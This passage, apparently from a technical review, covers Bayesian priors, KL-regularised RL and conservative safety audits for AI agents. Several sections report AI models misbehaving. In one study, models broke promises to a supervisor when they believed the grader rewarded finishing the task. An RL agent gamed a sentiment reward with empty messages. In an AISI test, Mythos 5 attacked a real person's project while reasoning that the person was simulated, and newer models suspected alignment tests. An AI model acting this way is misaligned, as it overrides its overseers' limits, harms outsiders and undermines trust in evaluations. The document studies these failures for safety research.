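Suppose that 90 per cent of the relevant training documents are routine logs, in which a valve leaks once in 1,000 openings, and 10 per cent are accident reports, in which it leaks half the time. With no records in the prompt, the model's predicted chance of a leak is 5.1 per cent, almost all of it due to the accident reports. After a prompt that lists five safe openings, the probability that the text is an accident report falls to 0.35 per cent, and the predicted chance of a leak falls to 0.27 per cent. People write up accidents more often than uneventful days, so a model with this prior may be more cautious about valves than the real leak rate warrants.

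Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial data set, where two types of network learned from examples in the prompt. The results depended on the order of the examples, and the networks sometimes did better with no examples than with a few. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in any order if the examples are independent, so the networks only roughly matched ideal updating. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models and also covers activation steering, in which engineers directly alter a network's internal activity.

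A model retains what it learns from its prompt only while that prompt is in use. An agent that has safely opened a valve 998 times, each in a separate session, starts the next session with its original expectations unless someone gives it a record of those sessions or retrains the model.

### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. Many add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network, or base model. The trained model π then maximises

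average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the base model and β is the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over the outputs x that the trained model produces. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the probability of the evidence. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for whole sequences of an agent's states.

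Suppose the base model opens a valve once in 10,000 times, and the reward is 1 for opening it and 0 for leaving it shut. With β = 0.5, the trained model opens it about 7 times in 10,000. With β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model opens the valve 69 per cent of the time. An action that the base model never takes keeps a probability of zero for any β, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

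The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model.

The prior in this equivalence also assigns probabilities to outputs rather than to world models. The reward is the designers' score, which may not depend on whether valves leak. A base model may rarely open the valve because its training text describes leaks, or because people in that text seldom had reason to open it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the model's caution reflects a belief about harm only in the first.

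### What a penalty towards an imitator permits

Developers hope the penalty will keep a model's behavior close to what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that it may fail if the base model is only a Bayesian imitation of those people. Such an imitator is uncertain about what its demonstrator would do in a new situation, so it assigns some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

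For example, a demonstrator might never open the red valve, while the imitator and the trained agent each open it once in 1,000 times. The imitator is a good copy, since the demonstrator's divergence from it is only 0.001. The agent matches the imitator exactly, so it receives no penalty. Yet the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the demonstrator never does.

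Their main theorem concerns an imitator with a universal prior. After any event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall at a plant, there is a policy that earns almost the highest reward possible under the imitator's mixture. The policy's total penalty for the rest of the agent's life is limited by the combined length of short descriptions of the goal, the event and one number needed to search for the policy, plus a small constant. This limit does not depend on how safely the demonstrator behaved.

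The proof uses the same technique as the safety proof for the pessimistic agent but reaches the opposite result. For every model of the demonstrator, the mixture contains a copy that predicts the same actions until E happens and then predicts those of the reward-seeking policy. If the copy's program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Data from before E cannot reduce this ratio. The total penalty for switching to the reward-seeking policy is therefore at most about Δ bits. If Δ is 1,000 and the agent runs for another million steps, the average penalty is 0.001 bits per step.

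More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral also served as the base model. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent had a fixed penalty budget for each one. With a budget of 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms),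 the agent can always produce a pattern that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with silence too, which scored a neutral 0.5. The first few empty messages incurred most of the penalty. After that, silence was the expected pattern and added little to the penalty. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved towards silence with moderate success. Another language model judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agent probably moved further from human behaviour than its penalty indicated.

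The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow a large change in behaviour if the new behaviour is simple. However, it did not involve an unprecedented event or a dangerous policy, and Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian imitator. The experiment also did not confirm that policies with nearly the highest reward are generally simple, and the danger depends on this.

Their remedy is to measure the penalty against a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps every plausible model of the demonstrator, using the same rule as the 2024 guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models put the chance of opening the red valve at 10, 1 and 0 per cent, the imitator puts it at 0 and the penalty for opening it is infinite. Where the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the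 probability that the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

### Whether one belief lies behind a model's answers

The earlier results on caution assume not only a well-behaved base model but also that the agent's beliefs fit together and determine what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite several studies that suggest language models don't meet these assumptions about beliefs. Zhu and Griffiths, and later Chen and colleagues, reported that models' probabilities break the rules of probability, and Pal and colleagues found that models' stated confidence does not match their actions.

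Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single hidden number could nevertheless predict what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 questions. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision that should depend on it. From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief z and used it to predict the rest, with the rule

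log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where b is positive. For the most capable models, the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

The models also faced the same decision in three versions. A model was told that it should act if the probability was above 10 per cent, that missing a case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that would win 9 units or lose 1. A risk-neutral agent would act above 10 per cent in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability before they would bet, which could be incoherence or risk aversion. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

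This is good evidence that capable models act on something like a belief in one-off decisions. But the lowest threshold tested was 5 per cent, and the probabilities that matter most for caution are much lower. The agent in the 999-loss example has to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The belief was also less stable than a written prior. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. Such an agent could open a valve on one run and refuse on the next, given the same evidence.

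A model can know a fact without using it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it looked for a key and a door in a grid. They decoded the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model lost by not taking the best action under its decoded beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs became vaguer as it reasoned, so better knowledge of its position doesn't explain the improvement. In three of its failures, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way but still chose to walk into it.

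The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. Part of the gap may come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

### Changing a belief by training

A more direct test is to change a model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers write thousands of articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true, then train a model to predict them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test whether models do what their developers want or what they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training.

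Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the claim in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They also found that changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. They therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite worlds, one where the grader wants something and the developers want its opposite, and one where these preferences are swapped. Each world took about 4,600 documents per party. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaves, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate.

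In one task, a model could finish its work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The models came from two stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that left out safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
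| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

These are some of the clearest results showing that changing a model's beliefs changes its behavior. However, both sets of documents made the earlier model more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to promises, so they may have had side effects. On some tasks, the models rarely recalled the new claims. The beliefs were also about what earns approval, and an agent can respond strongly to such beliefs while paying little attention to whether an action will hurt someone.

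### When a model knows that the target is real

A security incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the possibility that these results apply to trained language-model agents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a real person's unrelated software project. In its reasoning, the model had described the person as a simulated character. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

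If a false belief caused the model's attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the target was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of them, the model more often than not said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

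Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For most of them, the gap between answers and actions was smaller when the question was only whether the person was real.

The model may have had the facts but not used them in its decision, although a rule against attacking did affect it. Or its belief during the task may have differed from the one it reported when questioned, much as answers varied with the preceding reasoning in Smolin and Wilder's test. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. As the model went on with the task, it became more likely to answer that the person was simulated, although the evidence did not point that way. They also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave on the question, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the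 attack continue. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helps to complete tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic investigated similar reasoning in a separate incident and could not identify a single cause.

On either reading, giving such an agent accurate beliefs may not make it cautious. A Bayesian agent's beliefs influence its choice, but not the other way round. If a language model's reasoning instead favours conclusions that permit its plan, a warning in the prompt may have little effect once the plan is under way.

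Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the others did so in 8 per cent or fewer. When Mythos 5 and two of the other models held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning rather than harm or the limits of the task, so a low rate was not always a sign of caution. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often but were more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the improvement may not carry over to situations they believe are real.

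### Evidence that a belief drives caution

A model may refuse to open a valve because it expects a leak, or because training rewarded refusals whenever a request contained words like "pressure" and "irreversible". Refusals alone rarely show which explanation is right, but Højmark and colleagues' design could. One copy of the model would be trained on documents in which red valves often leak and blue ones rarely do, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. The documents would describe the valves but not how a careful operator behaves. If the caution comes from beliefs about leaks, the first copy should avoid red valves and the second blue ones. If it is a habit tied to certain words, both copies should be equally wary of both colors. The researchers would have to check that each copy recalls the new facts during the task, since otherwise equal wariness would be weak evidence of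 a habit.

Caution based on a belief should also depend on the size of the possible loss. If the loss in the 999-loss example fell to 99 units, a risk-neutral agent should accept a probability of loss ten times as high. A model that starts refusing at the same probability in both cases is probably following a rule.

Measuring how a model's forecasts change with evidence would give a more exact check and an estimate of its implicit prior. Suppose a model puts the chance of a leak at 10 per cent, then lowers it to 5 per cent after reading records of ten safe valve openings. If it updates like an agent with a Beta prior, that prior is Beta(1,9), and its estimate should fall to 1 per cent after 90 safe openings. If the eleventh opening leaks instead, its estimate should rise to about 9.5 per cent. Researchers could compare these predictions with the model's forecasts, shuffle the order of the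 records, and test whether its willingness to open the valve changes along with its forecasts.

A belief about leaks should affect other choices too, such as whether the model pays for an inspection, warns a colleague or accepts a bet on a leak. Tests of such a belief would have to run during long tasks as well as in short question-and-answer sessions, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked but attacked anyway.

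## Can the prior's influence on a decision be audited?

An auditor who has learned an agent's prior from its code or forecasts still has to find out how much that prior affects the agent's decisions. If a slightly different prior would have led the agent to refuse an action it took, somebody should be able to defend the prior it used. Statisticians developed robust Bayesian analysis for this kind of check. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Because the auditor varies the prior, the agent can keep a single prior and average as usual, unlike a maxmin agent.

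### Local and global checks

A local check measures how fast a conclusion changes when the prior starts to change. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, define this local sensitivity as a derivative. If g(θ) is the quantity of interest and α is a number that sets the shape of the prior, then

S = d E[g(θ)] / dα = Cov( g(θ), ∂ log p(θ | α) / ∂α )

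where the average and the covariance both use the posterior. The second equality, which statisticians have known for decades, saves a lot of work. An auditor who already has a sample from the posterior can calculate the covariance from it, without repeating the analysis under a new prior.

In the 999-loss example, an agent with the Beta(1,9999) prior acts at once because its mean harm probability is 0.0001, below the threshold of 0.001. The derivative of this mean with respect to the first parameter, a, is b / (a + b)², which is also about 0.0001. Raising a from 1 to 2 raises the mean only to 0.0002, and a would have to reach about 10 before the agent refused. By this check, small changes to the prior seem unlikely to change the decision.

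A global check instead finds the highest and lowest values that the conclusion takes over a whole class of priors. This is usually much harder, and Giordano and colleagues call it intractable or difficult except in special cases. *Local Sensitivity of Posterior Expectations* (Gustafson, 1996) estimates the range from the derivative in the worst direction, which works if the class is small enough that the conclusion changes roughly linearly within it.

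Maroufy and Marriott (2015), in *Local and global robustness in conjugate Bayesian analysis*, show how much a local check can miss. They drew 15 observations from a bell curve with a mean of 1, used a prior centred on 2, and then altered the prior's shape while keeping its mean. The worst alteration found by a global search moved the estimate by 120 per cent of its posterior standard deviation. The local check used the derivative to choose a direction, and going as far that way as the class of alterations allowed moved the estimate by only 56 per cent of that standard deviation.

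For safety, the main concern is whether the agent's choice changes. Kadane and Srinivasan study the sensitivity of the best decision and obtain derivatives for smooth problems, such as choosing a dose. But a choice between acting and refusing isn't smooth, because it changes only when the harm estimate crosses the threshold. The auditor can instead find the range of the harm estimate and check whether it includes the threshold.

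### Contaminating the prior in the 999-loss example

The contamination class contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) × π + ε × q

where π is the stated prior, q is any other prior and ε is a small share. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, used it to find the range of posterior probabilities. An ε of 1 per cent could represent an engineer who stands by the Beta(1,9999) prior but admits a 1 per cent chance of having misunderstood the valve.

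The contaminant that raises the harm estimate most puts all its weight on a single harm probability t, because spreading the weight would only mix in less damaging values. After n safe observations, the agent's mean harm probability is then

[ (1 − ε) × M × R + ε × t × (1 − t)^n ] / [ (1 − ε) × M + ε × (1 − t)^n ]

M is the probability of n safe outcomes under the stated prior, 9999 / (9999 + n), and R is the mean under that prior after those outcomes, 1 / (10,000 + n). The auditor tries different values of t and keeps the highest result. Before any data arrive, the worst contaminant assigns probability 1 to harm (t = 1), and the mean is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 0.0101. This is about ten times the threshold, so the decision changes to refusal.

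| Safe observations | Worst mean with 1% contamination | Smallest contamination that flips the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.36% |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.61% |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 1.09% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 21% |

Four safe observations bring the worst mean back below 0.001, because they quickly lower the probability of any hypothesis under which harm is common. The last column is often more useful to an auditor, since it doesn't require choosing ε first. Before the first attempt, the engineer would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the stated prior. After 100 safe attempts, even a 20 per cent chance of a mistake would not change the decision.

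The local check looked reassuring because it covered only other Beta priors with similar parameters. None of them gives noticeable weight to the hypothesis that the action always does harm, which is the kind of hypothesis that contamination adds.

An auditor may find some contaminants too strange to take seriously. Sivaganesan and Berger therefore work out the ranges when q must have a single peak. If the peak has to be at zero, as it is in the stated prior, the worst contaminant at the start is the uniform prior. The worst mean is then 0.0051 instead of 0.0101, and three safe observations are enough instead of four. *Local Robustness And Influence* keeps only contaminations that agree with the beliefs an expert has stated. It also identifies which of those beliefs affects the range most, so the analyst knows which to ask the expert about next.

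Contamination can also make a cautious agent bolder. An agent with the uniform prior first acts after 999 safe observations. Moving 1 per cent of its prior to the hypothesis that the action is perfectly safe cuts this to 268. Moving the same 1 per cent to a harm probability of about 0.0015 raises it to about 2,000, because a harm probability so slightly above the threshold takes many observations to rule out. Two engineers who agree on 99 per cent of the prior can therefore disagree by a factor of seven about how long the agent should wait.

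Berger and Berliner also consider choosing the prior in the class that makes the observations most probable. This would be a poor way to audit caution, because after a run of safe outcomes it always selects the contaminant under which harm is impossible.

### When the prior and the data conflict

A conclusion can depend heavily on the prior even after data arrive, if the prior made those data very improbable. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, call this prior-data conflict and describe it as the true value lying in the tails of the prior. They find that inferences based on how much the data change each belief are robust when there is no conflict, but may not be otherwise.

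They use a formula that Peter Huber published in 1973. Suppose the stated prior leads to a posterior probability P for some claim. The highest posterior probability over the contamination class is

(P + ε* × r) / (1 + ε* × r)

where ε* is ε / (1 − ε). The factor r compares two probabilities of the data: the highest that any value of θ fitting the claim gives, and the average under the stated prior. A surprise makes the average small and r large, so a tiny contamination can dominate the result.

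Suppose the agent with the Beta(1,9999) prior acts once and causes harm. The prior gave this outcome a probability of 0.0001, while the hypothesis of certain harm gives it 1, so r is 10,000. Under the stated prior, the probability that θ exceeds the threshold of 0.001 is still only 0.05 per cent. With 1 per cent contamination, it can be as high as 99 per cent. The agent's posterior mean is 0.0002, so it would act again, but the auditor should no longer trust that decision.

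A simple test for conflict is to add up the prior probabilities of all outcomes that were no more probable than the one observed. The Beta(1,9999) prior puts the probability of any harm in ten trials at about 1 in 1,000. If the third trial does harm, an auditor has good reason to re-examine where the prior came from. But this test can't detect every bad prior. The uniform prior gives the same probability to every possible number of harmful outcomes, so no count looks surprising. The test also can't be used before the first attempt, because there are no outcomes to check.

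A designer can prepare for conflict between the prior and the data by including the contamination in the prior. If the agent starts with a 0.05 per cent belief that the action always does harm, its mean estimate of the probability of harm is 0.0006, and it still acts. After one harmful outcome, that belief rises to 83 per cent and the agent stops. With the plain Beta(1,9999) prior, it would have acted ten times before stopping. Similarly, in Gustafson's examples, sensitivity under a bell-curve prior rises as the data move away from the prior's centre. Sensitivity is lower under a Cauchy prior, which gives more weight to extreme values.

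### Conservative Bayesian inference

A contamination class still starts from a complete prior, which assessors of safety-critical software often can't justify. They may be able to defend only one or two statements, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) considers every prior that fits those statements and uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

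Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply CBI to self-driving cars. Let X be the unknown probability of a fatal accident in each mile. The assessor states two partial beliefs:

P(X ≤ g) = c and P(X ≥ l) = 1

Here g is the engineering goal, and c is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets it. This confidence might come from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that can stop the car. The lower limit l is the best rate current technology could achieve, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

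The car then drives n miles with k fatalities, and the assessor wants to claim that X is no higher than some bound p, which is above g. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior has only two points. It puts the share c at a rate x₁ between l and g, and the remaining 1 − c at a rate x₃ above g. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is

c × A / [c × A + (1 − c) × B]

where A = x₁^k × (1 − x₁)^(n−k) and B = x₃^k × (1 − x₃)^(n−k) are the probabilities of the driving record at the two rates.

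If there are no fatalities, x₁ equals g and x₃ lies just above p. In other words, if the car meets its goal, it only just does so, and if it breaks the bound, it only just does that. A rate far above p would be less troublesome for the claim, because a few million safe miles would rule it out. For a confidence of 95 per cent, where the odds are 19 to 1, the number of miles needed is about

n = ln(19 × (1 − c) / c) / (p − g)

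Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues take this rate as p and set the engineering goal at one hundredth of it. They compare CBI with a widely cited RAND Corporation study that used a classical test. In that test, 95 per cent confidence means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of driving the observed miles without a fatality.

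| Method | Fatality-free miles needed to claim human-level safety |
|---|---|
| Classical test | 275 million |
| Uniform prior | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 176 million |
| CBI with 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| CBI with 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

CBI requires fewer miles than the classical test when c is above about one half. The worst case is then less demanding because the assessor already has strong evidence from other sources. At 95 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires no driving. The calculation shows that most of the argument for a 69-million-mile test depends on whether the 90 per cent is justified, so an auditor can focus on that figure.

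No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, g, because the stated beliefs allow a prior that places all the probability it assigns to values up to g exactly at g. As the claimed bound approaches g, the number of test miles needed to support it grows without limit.

### After a fatality

Zhao and colleagues also calculate the miles needed when the record includes fatalities. One case has 43 deaths and a bound 20 per cent below the human rate, and another has one death and a bound of 4.12 per billion miles.

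| Prior | Miles needed after 43 fatalities | Miles needed after one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys | 6.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| CBI with 90% prior confidence in the goal | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

With no fatalities, the uniform prior requires 56 per cent more miles than the Jeffreys prior. The gap is 21 per cent after one fatality and about 1 per cent after 43. The CBI figure is still 12 times higher after 43 fatalities, so an auditor who compared only the uniform and Jeffreys priors might wrongly conclude that the prior hardly matters by then.

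This is because fatalities change which prior is least favourable. The prior's 90 per cent share of probability moves from the engineering goal to the lowest possible rate, l, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate even one death would be extremely unlikely, so the record strongly favours the hypothesis that the car breaks the bound. Only a very long run of safe miles can reverse this.

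The answer now depends on l, which had almost no effect while the record was clean. If the assessor raises l to one in 10¹² miles, the requirement after one fatality falls from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. If l is zero, one fatality reduces the lowest possible confidence to zero, and no further driving can restore it. Few engineers could say whether one in 10¹² or one in 10¹⁵ is right, so an auditor should report results for both.

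### A worst case for the wrong question

The worst prior for one claim may be harmless for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that using it for the wrong claim always errs towards optimism, because no prior can be worse for a claim than that claim's own worst prior.

The 999-loss example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the harm probability is at most 0.0001. An agent that averages acts on the mean harm probability, while a regulator might ask for 95 per cent confidence that the harm probability is at most 0.001. The least favourable prior for the regulator's claim puts the other 10 per cent just above 0.001. The least favourable prior for the mean puts that 10 per cent at a much higher harm probability, which depends on the number of safe trials so far.

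| Claim to support | Safe trials needed, with the right worst-case prior | Safe trials needed, with the other claim's worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm probability is below 0.001 | 44 | 0 |
| 95% confidence that the harm probability is at most 0.001 | 830 | 2 |

The regulator's worst-case prior has a mean of only 0.00019, so an auditor who used it to check the agent's decision would approve the action before any trials. To an auditor who used the other prior, two safe trials would seem to establish what actually takes 830. Both auditors could truthfully say they had used a worst-case prior, so an audit report should state which quantity its prior is the worst case for.

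### Records that leave out the kind of failure

An audit can also go wrong because of the data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's next manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. A detailed log counts these errors separately, while a coarse log counts them together.

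A worst-case analysis of the coarse log may not be cautious enough, as a small example shows. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a monitor is good, meaning that it produces 9 false alarms and 1 missed danger per 10,000 decisions. A bad monitor produces 50 of each. The monitor makes one error in 500 decisions. From the coarse log, which does not record the type of error, the probability that the monitor is good is 98.8 per cent. If the full log shows that the error was a false alarm, the probability is 99.3 per cent, but if it was a missed danger, the probability is only 94.3 per cent. An assessor who requires 95 per cent would therefore pass the monitor on the coarse log but fail it on the full log if the error was a missed danger.

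For any fixed prior, the coarse answer is a weighted average of the answers for each possible breakdown of the errors, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them but can easily be higher. CBI guarantees the worst case only for the evidence it is given, and the coarse log omits the breakdown of the errors, which is relevant.

Salako and Muhammad prove four theorems, covering both kinds of log and two kinds of prior belief about how low the error rates can be. In their example, the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor errs at most 1.09 times in ten billion decisions. All four theorems give the same result while there are no errors, but their results differ widely after one. If the error comes after about 900 billion error-free decisions, the assessor needs roughly ten billion more error-free decisions to regain confidence with the coarse log, and about ten trillion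 with the detailed log.

That figure assumes a minimum rate for each kind of error. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the total, a single error reduces confidence to zero permanently. This is because the least favourable prior can assign zero probability to a good monitor making the kind of error that has just occurred, so the error proves that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who objects that nobody believes this can rule it out by producing evidence for a minimum rate of each kind.

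When a better log isn't available, Salako and Muhammad recommend running the detailed analysis for every possible breakdown of the errors and using the lowest result. For example, two errors could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each, which gives three cases to check. Using the lowest result restores the guarantee, although that result may be too low to support any claim. Their method also assumes that somebody has correctly judged whether each decision was an error. If the monitor stopped the car, that person has to work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation.

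### Dependent trials and updated software

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent and have the same probability of failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the independence assumption because failures can cluster, as when a car drives into a storm or a program's memory is corrupted. If an assessor has some doubt about independence, a long record without failures can eventually lower confidence in the software. The software may have avoided failure only because conditions stayed easy, and this explanation becomes more likely as the run gets longer. They conclude that some systems should not enter operational testing until the assessor has enough confidence from other sources, because good results would not help.

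Software updates raise a similar problem. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million fatality-free miles needed to support a claim of human-level safety, and its maker releases a new version of the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. Zhao and colleagues find that if the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed in total. This is because the assessor began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief linking the new version to the old. The problem matters for AI agents because their developers may retrain them many times a year.

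### More beliefs, and what they are worth

Early CBI results each covered a special case, typically with one or two stated beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for any number of beliefs. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and states a probability for each. The assessor wants to know the chance that the software will handle its next m tasks without failure.

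The least favourable prior again puts each interval's probability at a single point. Most of these points are interval endpoints, and the analyst finds the rest by solving an equation. As the intervals become narrower, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior. An auditor can therefore add beliefs one at a time and see how much evidence each one replaces.

In one comparison, software must complete enough tasks to give a probability of about 99 per cent that the next 46 will all succeed. Under the uniform prior, it needs 4,602 successes with no failures. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. With only these probabilities fixed, the software needs 46,861 successes. The uniform prior's exact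 shape within the ranges, which an assessor may never have thought about, therefore removes about nine tenths of the requirement. After nine failures, the totals are 46,239 and 245,460 tasks, so the second requirement is about five times the first, down from about ten times.

Salako and Muhammad distinguish conservative assessment from a robustness check, which compares the highest and lowest answers. If those answers are far apart, the prior matters. A conservative assessment needs only the least favourable answer, and it can approve a system despite a wide range if that answer is good enough. An auditor who suspects that an agent is too timid would also need the most favourable answer.

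### Auditing an agent with millions of hypotheses

An agent with a long list of world models is easier to check than it may seem, at least for a single action. For each model i, the auditor needs Lᵢ, the probability that it gave to the agent's whole record, and hᵢ, the probability of harm that it predicts for the proposed action. The auditor also needs the average of Lᵢ under the prior, L, and the agent's own estimate of harm, H. Moving a share ε of the prior to model i changes the estimate to

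[ (1 − ε) × L × H + ε × Lᵢ × hᵢ ] / [ (1 − ε) × L + ε × Lᵢ ]

The worst contamination from the list is the model for which this is highest. With ten million models, the auditor has to do ten million short calculations, which a computer can do quickly. The agent would have to keep the two figures for every model, including those it has almost ruled out, because a contaminated prior might make them probable again.

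If nobody has tried the action, a model may fit the record as well as the average does and still predict certain harm. The estimate is then (1 − ε) × H + ε, however long the record of other actions is. With H at 0.0001, a share ε of 0.09 per cent is enough to change the decision, as it was for the valve before any data. The audit narrows the dispute to whether that model should have that share of the prior, but it doesn't settle whether the action is safe.

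Models outside the list are a much bigger difficulty. Suppose the agent has watched 100 tosses of a fair coin. A model with the exact results built in gives the record a probability of 1, while the fair-coin model gives it about one in 10³⁰. If the first model also predicts disaster from the next action, a prior share of about one in 10³³ is enough to change the decision. Nearly every decision by an agent with a long record would therefore fail the audit if there were no limits on the contaminant. Gustafson found a related result for ordinary statistical models, where the class of alternative priors must narrow as the number of unknown quantities grows if the results are to stay sensible. There is no agreed rule for narrowing the class for an agent's world models without leaving out a real danger.

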